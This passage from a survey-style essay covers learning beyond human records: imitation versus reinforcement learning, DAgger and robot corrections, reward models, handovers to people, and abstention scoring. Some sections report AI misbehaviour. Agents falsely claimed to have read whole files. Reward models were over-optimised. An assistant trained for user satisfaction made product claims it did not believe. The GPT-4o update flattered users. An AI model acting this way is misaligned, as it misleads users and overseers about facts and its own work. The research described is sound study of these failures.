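They also prove that adding tools extends the set of inputs a system can handle, and admit that this is true by definition. The set includes every input for which some sequence of tool calls would work, whether or not the agent would choose it, so the practical benefit depends on what the agent chooses. Suppose 20 percent of questions need an outside fact. If the agent recognises 60 percent of them and finds the right answer in 90 percent of its searches, tools let it correctly answer 10.8 percent of all questions that it would otherwise get wrong, and it still gets the other 9.2 percent wrong.

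Recognizing that something is missing may be the hardest part. In the file reviews described earlier, agents claimed to have read everything although their own context showed that they had not. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent's failures are at least easier to notice, because a person can inspect the documents it retrieved and the output of its tools. They concede that tools can fail in new ways and that errors can build up over several steps.

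They report no new experiments. Few existing systems meet their definition, which requires at least one response that updates the model's parameters. Their evidence is that many successful techniques have one or more of the four features, which supports the claim that outside information and checks help, but not the stronger claim that a system needs all four. They also withdrew an earlier claim that the agent approach contains all the others, because an agent can't make up for everything that training on varied data does beforehand.

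### Imitation with more data

If training on checked attempts takes a model beyond its record, the benefit may come from reinforcement learning itself or from the attempts. Many researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning generalises while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, memorises. Hou and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons of the two methods gave imitation much less data.

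Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and a broad set of other reasoning tasks, such as planning and science. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem raised its average score from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other tasks. As is usual in such comparisons, a model trained to imitate one correct solution per problem did about as well as the reinforcement learning model in mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

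The researchers then trained a model by imitation on more solutions to the same problems. With about 39,000 correct attempts, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, it came close to the reinforcement learning model on the other tasks. With about 98,000 incorrect attempts added, to match the total from reinforcement learning, it did as well or better. Wrong attempts may help because many of their steps are right. The best results came from training on a mixture of 90 percent attempts from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10 percent from a larger model, Qwen3-14B. This mixture beat reinforcement learning on the other tasks.

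Hou and colleagues attribute the effect to rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods used in the attempts, which gave 138 methods, most of them uncommon. Larger collections covered more of the uncommon methods, and models trained on those collections used them more often on new tasks. The methods have a long tail too, and more data helps because the model can generate the rare cases itself.

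On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, a model trained to imitate one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1 percent, while the reinforcement learning model scored 45.7 percent. Random guessing would score about 10 percent, so the imitating model probably failed to give its answers in a form that the scoring program recognised. Some of the gap between the two methods' averages may therefore come from how well the models followed the answer format, not how well they reasoned.

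The study weakens the idea that reinforcement learning has a special ability to generalise, but it does not support relying on a fixed human record, because the most useful examples for imitation came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning with a checker. A developer without such a model or a checker has no obvious source for 138,000 varied solutions.

### Checkable and open-ended work

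In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is the work needed to judge answers. A program can check 138,000 mathematics answers with almost no human effort, but a person who spent ten minutes judging each of 138,000 business plans would need 23,000 hours, or more than 11 years of full-time work.

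In experiments by Hou and colleagues, training in mathematics raised scores on other subjects, but most of those subjects also had answers that a program could score. The gains therefore show transfer mostly between checkable tasks, and are weak evidence that such training would improve business plans. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence that open-ended work can improve, because people judge the results and scores have risen steeply.

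The most direct reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that people keep turning open-ended tasks into checkable ones. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level mathematics problems and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish without expert review whether such proofs were correct. Eight months later, OpenAI obtained a formal version of the local smoothing proof in a day. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that anyone in the field with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formally verify their own papers.

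Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether mathematicians understand it or can use its ideas elsewhere. Mathematicians want to do both, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that they were racing to simplify AI proofs. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as a form of raw research data, and it asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the new results mean. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to put mathematics into formal code, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

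The same thing happens with other kinds of work. Suppose a program can check eight of the ten requirements in the previous section's example project. An agent that always satisfies those eight and satisfies each of the other two 80 percent of the time, independently, has 64 percent of its work accepted. More training against the checker can't raise that figure, so the developer has to find a way to check the last two requirements or ask people to judge them.

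## Human feedback: correcting a system on its own outputs

Recordings of skilled people show how to do a task well, but rarely how to recover from a beginner's mistakes. Suppose a program learns to steer from 100 hours of good driving. The drivers keep to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of steering back from the edge of the road. Another 100 hours like these would hardly help. But once the program starts driving, it will sooner or later drift to the edge, and a person in the passenger seat can show it how to steer back.

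The situations in which a system needs help depend on its own mistakes, so nobody can record them all in advance. Likewise, an editor can't reject the poor charts a particular model tends to draw until the model draws them.

### How small mistakes grow

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations, called behaviour cloning, treats each recorded moment as a separate example. The input is the situation and the label is what the expert did. Suppose the trained system chooses wrongly in 1 percent of the situations that the expert recorded, so e = 0.01. If that rate held throughout a task of T = 100 steps, the system would make eT = 1 mistake per task on average. But a wrong action can lead to a situation that no expert recorded, where the error rate may be far higher.

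In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is also wrong. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most e, and it then spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Adding up all the steps gives

expected mistakes ≤ eT + e(T − 1) + … + e = eT(T + 1)/2

The total can therefore grow with the square of T. With 100 steps the sum is 50.5, which is too high because the first mistake can happen only once. The exact average in this worst case is 37.

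| Steps in the task | Average mistakes if the copy never recovers | Average mistakes if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general limit on extra cost as T²e and notes that the cost does grow this way in some tasks. In one example it cites, a second mistake can cancel the first, yet the average for 100 steps is still about 29. A held-out test would not reveal the problem, because held-out demonstrations also contain only situations the expert encountered. The copy would score 99 percent on them in every row of the table.

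### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains a copy on demonstrations and lets it perform the task. An expert then labels each situation the copy reached with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new copy and repeats the process, finally keeping the copy that does best in validation. For this method, the limit is

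extra cost ≤ uTe + a constant

Here e is the error rate of the best available rule in the situations that the copies reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the main term is 1 if a wrong action loses one step, and 5 if it takes five steps to recover. If a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, and the limit is T²e again.

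The guarantee also requires enough rounds of correction, roughly in proportion to uT, and a training method that does nearly as well over all the rounds as the best single rule. The guarantee doesn't ensure that e stays at 0.01. The situations a learner gets itself into may be harder than those the expert encounters, and then even the best rule will make more mistakes.

The team tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. Training on more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger and one lap of about 1,000 images per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a system trained only on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped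 well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck.

### When demonstrations are enough

Ross and colleagues take the error rate e as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how many mistakes remain after training on n complete demonstrations, and found that copying can do much better than the T² limit suggests. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the expert's rule is one of the rules the learner can represent. Training must maximise the probability of the expert's actions, as it does for language models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

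extra cost ≤ 8R ln(2N/δ)/n

where N is the number of rules the learner can represent and R is the largest total reward possible in the task. The length of the task appears only through R and N. With a million candidate rules, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the copy loses at most 1 percent of R, whether a task takes ten steps or 10,000.

N stays the same as tasks get longer only if the learner applies one shared rule at every step. A longer demonstration then provides more examples of that rule, so e tends to fall as T rises. If T doubles and e halves, T²e only doubles. Foster and colleagues also prove that under these conditions, no method that uses live corrections can in general do better by more than a constant factor.

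Corrections can still help when the learner can't represent the expert's rule, which is common. In the Mario experiment, the planning program could read the game's full internal state, while the copy had only image features. A human demonstrator may likewise act on facts that are missing from the learner's input. Foster and colleagues also construct tasks in which the expert's first move is hard to imitate but a wrong first move is easy to correct. In their experiments, copies of a simulated walker and an Atari player did not get worse as tasks grew longer, but copies that had to close brackets in the right order did, because longer strings require a more complicated rule.

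### Robots that learn from interventions

Robot developers now often combine demonstrations with corrections. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot trained to do housework. Its success rate at folding clothes rose from 34 percent with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84 percent with 120 hours, and was 82 percent with 160 hours.

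In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues began with a model that succeeded 58 percent of the time and let it work under supervision. When it failed or needed help, an operator took control, corrected or completed the current step and handed control back. The researchers trained the model on these corrections and an equal number of ordinary demonstrations, with more corrections for the steps it did worst. Its success rate rose to 74, 82 and then 93 percent over three rounds.

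The two experiments started from different models, so the difference between 84 and 93 percent doesn't directly measure what corrections add. The 58 percent model was also well below the level that demonstrations alone had reached, so more demonstrations might have produced part of its gain. The last round is the best evidence for corrections, because it took the robot well past the point where demonstrations had stopped helping in the other experiment.

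*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also has operators move the robot back to a familiar position before they show it how to complete the step. Going back should be easier to learn than finishing. When hanging a shirt, for example, the robot can retry from many positions, but the shirt hangs properly in only a few. If each attempt at a step succeeds 60 percent of the time and the robot can always go back, three attempts are enough 94 percent of the time. Ordinary demonstrations seldom show anyone going back. In a sample from DROID, a widely used robot dataset, fewer than 4 percent of episodes did.

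With five hours of data, Hu and colleagues' robot hung up a shirt in 47 of 60 trials, or 78 percent. Another laboratory had reached 75 percent on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots and setups differed, so a comparison on Hu and colleagues' own robot is fairer. On that robot, training on demonstrations alone required at least twice as much data to reach the same performance.

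The idea also works for coding agents, though the gains so far are smaller. In Lauffer, Deng and colleagues' *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a stronger AI model acts as the expert and takes over a weaker model's work at a random point. In one case, the weaker model had spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert found and fixed it. Models trained on the expert's part of successful attempts solved 13 to 14 percent more problems on SWE-bench Verified, in relative terms, than models trained on full demonstrations. The larger of the two trained models solved 40.0 percent. An earlier model trained on full demonstrations solved 36.4 percent when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2 percent, so differences between test runs can be as large as the gain.

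A person who corrects a robot can also supply facts that its sensors miss. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a robot that people correct in ordinary language. If the robot misjudges depth and lets go of an object too far above a surface, a person immediately sees the gap, which is hard to detect in the camera images. A person can also tell the robot to close its gripper slowly so that a baseball doesn't slip.

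### Choosing between two answers

An essay or a chart usually has no single correct next step for an expert to demonstrate, but people can often say which of two versions they prefer. A reward model turns such choices into scores. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A leads by 1 and 95 percent if A leads by 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and surprising choices change the scores more. If A leads by 1 and a rater chooses B, the correction is 2.7 times as strong as when the rater chooses A.

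The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well, while limiting how far it moves from its starting version. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, averaged over the new model's answers. A model that stops giving half of its answers and doubles the probability of the rest has moved by ln 2, or about 0.69.

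Training on human feedback made language models much more useful. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 2022 experiment found that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training. Both models had learned from recorded text, and the smaller one had also learned from feedback which of its possible answers people wanted.

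### Better is not the same as finished

Every comparison includes an answer that lost, so comparisons supply some of the rejections that a file of finished work leaves out. But comparisons alone can't establish when work is good enough. A client may prefer one of two ring designs but refuse to pay for either. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of its predictions. An agent could use a reward model trained on such choices to decide which draft to keep, but not whether to stop drafting.

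To find the missing threshold, a developer can also ask raters whether they would accept each answer. If t is the score at which they accept half of the answers, a similar formula applies:

P(A accepted) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − t)))

To deliver only work with a 95 percent chance of acceptance, an agent then has to continue until its score is about 3 above t.

The formulas also assume that everyone shares one scale. If half of the raters strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones, the reward model gives both kinds the same score, as it would if no rater had a preference. An individual client applies their own standard, not this average. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default can't capture every preference of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

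### Training too hard against a reward model

Like a driving system trained to copy a human driver, a reward model can fail on cases unlike its training data. It learns from comparisons between answers that an earlier model wrote, but the language model's answers change as it is trained. Zhao points out that the new answers may have lengths or formats that were rare in the comparisons, so the reward model has to extrapolate. If raters preferred longer answers because those contained more information, the reward model may go on rewarding length when the extra words add nothing.

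*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which training favours a rare, poor answer. A model gives two common answers 49 percent of the time each and a rare one 2 percent of the time. The common answers have acceptability 0.9 and 0.6, and the rare one 0.4. The learned score gives 60 percent of its weight to acceptability and 40 percent to a spurious feature. If only the rare answer has that feature, at full strength, the common answers score 0.54 and 0.36 and the rare one scores 0.64. The table shows what happens as the developer lets training move the model further from its starting point.

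| KL divergence from the start | Share of the rare answer | Average learned score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.32 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.81 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 3.05 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces the worse common answer with the better one. Later it replaces both with the rare answer, and the learned score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The *Wasserstein* paper describes a controlled 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues found the same pattern, using a stronger reward model as the standard of true quality.

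Decline isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The dangerous errors are those that favour particular answers, because training makes those answers more common.

More human data delays the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the largest true improvement across the different numbers of answers. This improvement closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.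 The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but growth proportional to the number of comparisons fitted far worse.

In their theory, the task is like choosing the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by 40 percent. Doubling the improvement achieved with 600 would take 130 billion comparisons. The theory also implies that the limit on movement should grow only with the logarithm of M, so going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons justifies roughly doubling the limit.

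Aouad and colleagues could find the best stopping point because they had the large model's scores for every answer. A developer without those scores has to keep asking people to judge answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, although each round brings less improvement. This applies DAgger's remedy to the reward model, since people judge answers from the current language model.

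### Raters who cannot see what is missing

Fresh feedback doesn't help if raters make the same mistake each time. Suppose nine raters each pick the better answer 70 percent of the time, independently. Their majority picks it 90 percent of the time. But if none of the nine knows the fact that makes an answer wrong, a unanimous vote for it is no evidence that it is right. Random errors are a milder problem. When Aouad and colleagues randomly altered the choices in their experiments so that about a third differed from the true ranking, the improvement still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way.

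In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simulated shop to study what happens when raters lack some of the facts. The user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, while an AI assistant can see some or all of the product details. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear. They compared an assistant based on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

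| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Each kind had the same number of cases, so the share of positive claims that the assistant's information supported fell from 73 to 39 percent. Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers and found that its claims no longer matched those beliefs, so it had not simply lost track of the facts. A user who can't check a feature is equally pleased by a true claim and a false one, so training on that user's satisfaction rewards both equally. A rater who could see the product details would penalise the false claim.

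Raters can also mistake an answer that only looks complete for a complete one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a test for this bias in reward models. A language model rewrites an answer to touch on many aspects of the question without enough detail on any of them. The language model then rewrites the vague version to make it specific again, at about the same length. Because the two versions differ mainly in vagueness, a reward model that scores the vague one higher has learned to reward the appearance of coverage.

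### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

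A modest change in weights can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.90 to 0.82. If they count for 40 percent, the flattering answer does, 0.84 to 0.80.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user test had much the same weakness as the ratings used in training, since both measured whether people liked the answers at the time. Simon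 Willison quotes OpenAI's first explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI then added tests for flattery and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

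### Scoring guides and expert raters

A written scoring guide lists criteria for judging an answer, such as "names the source of the data" or "admits when a fact is unknown". A person or a model marks each criterion instead of giving a general impression, and the total can serve as a reward. The guide includes reasons that a bare preference leaves out, and it can require the grader to check the answer against the facts.

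Written criteria don't guarantee that people will agree. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed criteria for several kinds of misleading text, such as true statements that leave out an important risk, and had a language model apply them. In their two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, people agreed with one another little more than chance would produce, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The model matched the majority's judgement in 70 to 90 percent of cases, and in every case where at least 80 percent of the participants agreed. A model can therefore apply a guide cheaply where people share a clear view. Where they are divided, its judgement is hard to interpret because there is little agreement for it to match.

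The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed far more often, but they judged each project as a whole, and most of the work was plainly bad. A guide contains only the requirements its writers thought of and could put into words, so it works best alongside an overall judgement.

Experts are more likely to notice what a guide omits, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o. But their time is expensive, and their judgements also vary, as the software maintainers' did in METR's study. A developer could have experts write the guide and judge the cases where other graders disagree, and use a model to grade the clear cases.

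### An editor's 30,000 edits

Every, the company whose chief executive argued that models learn only from work already done, has tried to capture the standard of its editor in chief, Kate Lee. In an interview for Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*, Dan Shipper says he collected 30,000 of her past edits and used them to write a prompt for a copy-editing agent. He then ran the prompt on her old documents and revised it repeatedly to improve the results. Staff can now ask the agent for a "Kate copy edit", and it suggests changes in their documents.

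An edit is more informative than a published article because it preserves both the wording Lee rejected and the wording she chose, so each of the 30,000 edits is in effect a comparison. The edits still don't capture all of her standard. An edit doesn't necessarily show why she made it, and a sentence she left alone may have been good, or only good enough for that day's deadline.

Shipper had wanted to automate this work since GPT-3 and says it only recently started to succeed. He credits the edits and newer models that follow detailed instructions better and can operate a word processor. So the earlier difficulty came partly from models' limited ability to apply an editor's standard, not only from the lack of a record of it.

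Testing a prompt on the documents used to develop it overstates how well it will do on new ones, just as training error does for a spam filter. Repeated revision can also raise the score without improving the work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which one change to a prompt raised a model's score for matching the expected reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt made the model mimic the expected wording but did not make it more precise at identifying defects. A fairer test of Every's agent would use articles written after the prompt was finished and count the changes that Lee still makes.

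Shipper says the agent is not perfect and copy editing still cannot be fully automated. Lee continues to correct its work, and the agent learns from the changes it missed. Her new corrections show what the agent overlooks or gets wrong, unlike her old edits, which mostly show how she repairs other people's writing.

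## Recognising unfamiliar cases and handing them to people

Human feedback improves a system's later work, but it comes too late for the case the system has just got wrong. If a developer can estimate beforehand how likely the system is to be wrong, the system can pass the riskiest cases to a person, which is called a handover.

### The handover rule

The rule is the same as the one for asking a user a question. If p is the probability of an error, L is the damage an error does and c is the cost of help, a handover is worthwhile when

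p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

If an error costs $500 and help from a person costs $5 per case, the system should hand over every case with more than a 1 percent chance of error. Suppose a company has 10,000 cases, of which 9,000 have a 0.2 percent chance of error and 1,000 have a 5 percent chance. If the system handles them all, errors cost $34,000 on average. If people handle them all, help costs $50,000. Handing over only the riskier 1,000 reduces the total to $14,000.

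If the system also receives 100 cases of a kind absent from the training data, it again estimates an error rate of 0.2 percent. It hands none of them to people and gets 30 percent wrong. Those errors cost $15,000, more than the other 10,000 cases together, whereas handing over all 100 would have cost $500.

A model's estimates of how likely its answers are to be correct tend to be least reliable on unfamiliar cases, because they come from the same training data as the answers. For example, a spam filter might score a message by the share of its words that the recipient has used before. A common way of converting this score into a probability gives a more extreme probability the further the score is from the threshold. A new customer's first letter, written in Portuguese, may share no words with the recipient's mail. It would then score 0, and the filter would give it the highest probability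 of being spam, even if the training data contained no Portuguese.

### Confidence, distance and disagreement

The easiest warning sign to obtain is low confidence from the model itself. Developers can ask a language model whether a proposed answer is true and measure the probability it assigns to "True". They then calibrate this probability on questions with known answers.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested such a filter on the open model Qwen3-14B. The system showed an answer only if its calibrated probability was above a threshold of either 65 or 85 percent. It answered 20.2 percent of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and got 23.0 percent of those wrong. The researchers then trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. With the selector, the system answered 30.9 percent of the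 questions and got 14.5 percent of those wrong. Per 1,000 questions, the selector raised the number of correct answers from about 156 to 264, while the number of wrong answers stayed at roughly 45.

The researchers also tested the selector on NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions, without recalibrating it. It scored better than the original filter but worse than a system that never answers. Under their scoring, this means the answers it showed fell short of at least one of the two required accuracy levels. The shift between two sets of factual questions in English is mild compared with many that occur after a system is released.

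A second approach is to measure how far a case lies from the training data, often with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.8. A person two standard deviations above average in both is at a distance of 2.1 from the centre. A person of the same height but two standard deviations below average in weight is at a distance of 6.3, although both people's measurements are equally far from average. For a neural network, developers usually compute the distance from the network's internal numbers, so the method can miss a difference that the network doesn't represent.

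Developers can also train several models and hand a case to a person when the models disagree. With the image classifiers from the underspecification experiments, handing over every picture on which two copies disagree would catch only about half of the objects in unusual settings, along with a quarter of the ordinary pictures. This method also fails when all the copies have learned the same shortcut, such as judging by the background, because they will then agree that a cow on a beach is a camel. Comparing several answers from one language model has the same weakness, and Terven and colleagues note that consistent errors can escape such methods.

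### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

A model trained on much of the internet has seen some version of almost everything, so it is hard to say which inputs are out of distribution for it. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, therefore started with a small model for which they knew this. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on simple stories with essentially no typos, then gave it stories with typos.

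The researchers examined the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds such a list from a small selection of learned patterns, called concepts. If an input is unlike the training data, the autoencoder should need more concepts, rebuild the list less accurately, or both. The researchers combined the two signs in an energy score:

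energy = (reconstruction error) / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on training text, zᵢ is the strength of concept i in the new input, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which that concept is active. A concept active in half the training examples adds nothing to the score, while one active in one example in a thousand adds 6.9 times its strength.

A middle layer of the model activated nearly 30 percent more concepts when every word contained a typo than it did on clean text. With typos in half of the words, the average energy rose from 527.9 to 568.7. But with typos in only 20 percent of the words, the scores overlapped too much with those of clean text for any cut-off to separate the two well.

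On the same texts, energy had almost no correlation with Mahalanobis distance or with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are. The three methods therefore pick out different texts and can't replace one another. Energy was the best of the three for choosing texts for further training, but that is a different task from predicting errors.

Suresh and colleagues also added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

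| Model | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy with typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

These are small or older models, and the best current ones may be less sensitive. The result still complicates the idea of handing over whatever is unfamiliar, because the handover rule requires the probability of an error, and unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to it. The internet is full of typos, so they can hardly be new to these models, yet accuracy fell. Most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's written reasoning suggested that it had detected them. A model can also be right about something entirely new, as OpenAI's models were when they proved the local smoothing conjecture.

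### When detection cannot be learned

A detector learns only from familiar cases but must later recognise unfamiliar ones of any kind. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible. They call detection learnable if the detector's error rate approaches the lowest that any rule of its type could achieve as the number of familiar examples grows.

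Detection is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar cases can have any distributions, because the two can overlap. Suppose the same message can come from an ordinary customer or from a new kind of fraudster. The best decision depends on how common the fraud is, and a record of ordinary mail contains no information about that.

Detection can be impossible even when the two groups don't overlap. In the example of messages with scores at odd and even thousandths, no score belonged to both groups, but a threshold could barely distinguish them. Fang and colleagues prove that when the two groups may be separated in any way, learning fails for every family of detectors with a finite VC dimension, provided the family can flag any given case and can accept an unlimited number of cases. An extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar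 results for detectors that only need to rank cases by how unfamiliar they are.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar cases is not enough to guarantee that a detector can learn to tell them apart, even if it can use any rule. Any finite record is consistent with infinitely many ways of dividing the two.

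But they also show that a simple detector works if every unfamiliar case is more than some known distance from every familiar one. The detector accepts only cases within that distance of a recorded example. It never accepts an unfamiliar case, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the record grows. If the familiar cases also occupy a region of limited size, the researchers can state in advance how many examples are enough.

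Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect one method to work everywhere. A builder has to know something about how unfamiliar cases will differ from the training data, but the most dangerous ones, such as fraudulent messages that imitate ordinary mail, may differ very little.

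### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee even if the model's probabilities are poor. Suppose a hospital has a model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and records of 99 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data. For each patient, the hospital computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. It sorts these numbers and uses the 90th smallest as a cut-off. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the cut-off.

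The list contains the true diagnosis at least 90 percent of the time, because the new patient's number for that diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order, and in 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off. The hospital could let the system act when the list contains only one diagnosis and send the patient to a doctor otherwise.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 patients is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If the new patient comes from a different population, the condition may fail, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. Conformal prediction can therefore help control errors on familiar cases but offers no general protection on unfamiliar ones.

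The 90 percent is an average over all patients. The list could include the true diagnosis for 95 percent of the patients in a common group that makes up nine tenths of the total, and for only 45 percent of the rest. The figure also may not hold for the patients with only one diagnosis on their list. Terven and colleagues make a similar point about conformal methods for withholding answers, which limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system does not answer. If that limit is 5 percent and the system answers only 20 percent of questions, up to a quarter of its answers may be wrong.

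### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

Developers can also train and test models in ways that encourage them to decline to answer, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right raises the average score.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, the average score for answering is

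p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a target of 50 percent, 3 points at 75 percent and 9 points at 90 percent. In the example with $500 errors and $5 help, the system should act only if it is at least 99 percent sure, which corresponds to a penalty of 99 points. The underlying rule is old. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) credits it to Chow, and lists two benchmarks, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, whose scoring already takes abstention into account.

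*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a later test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined more questions as the stated target rose. But at targets of 75 and 90 percent, all four still scored lower than a model that never answers.

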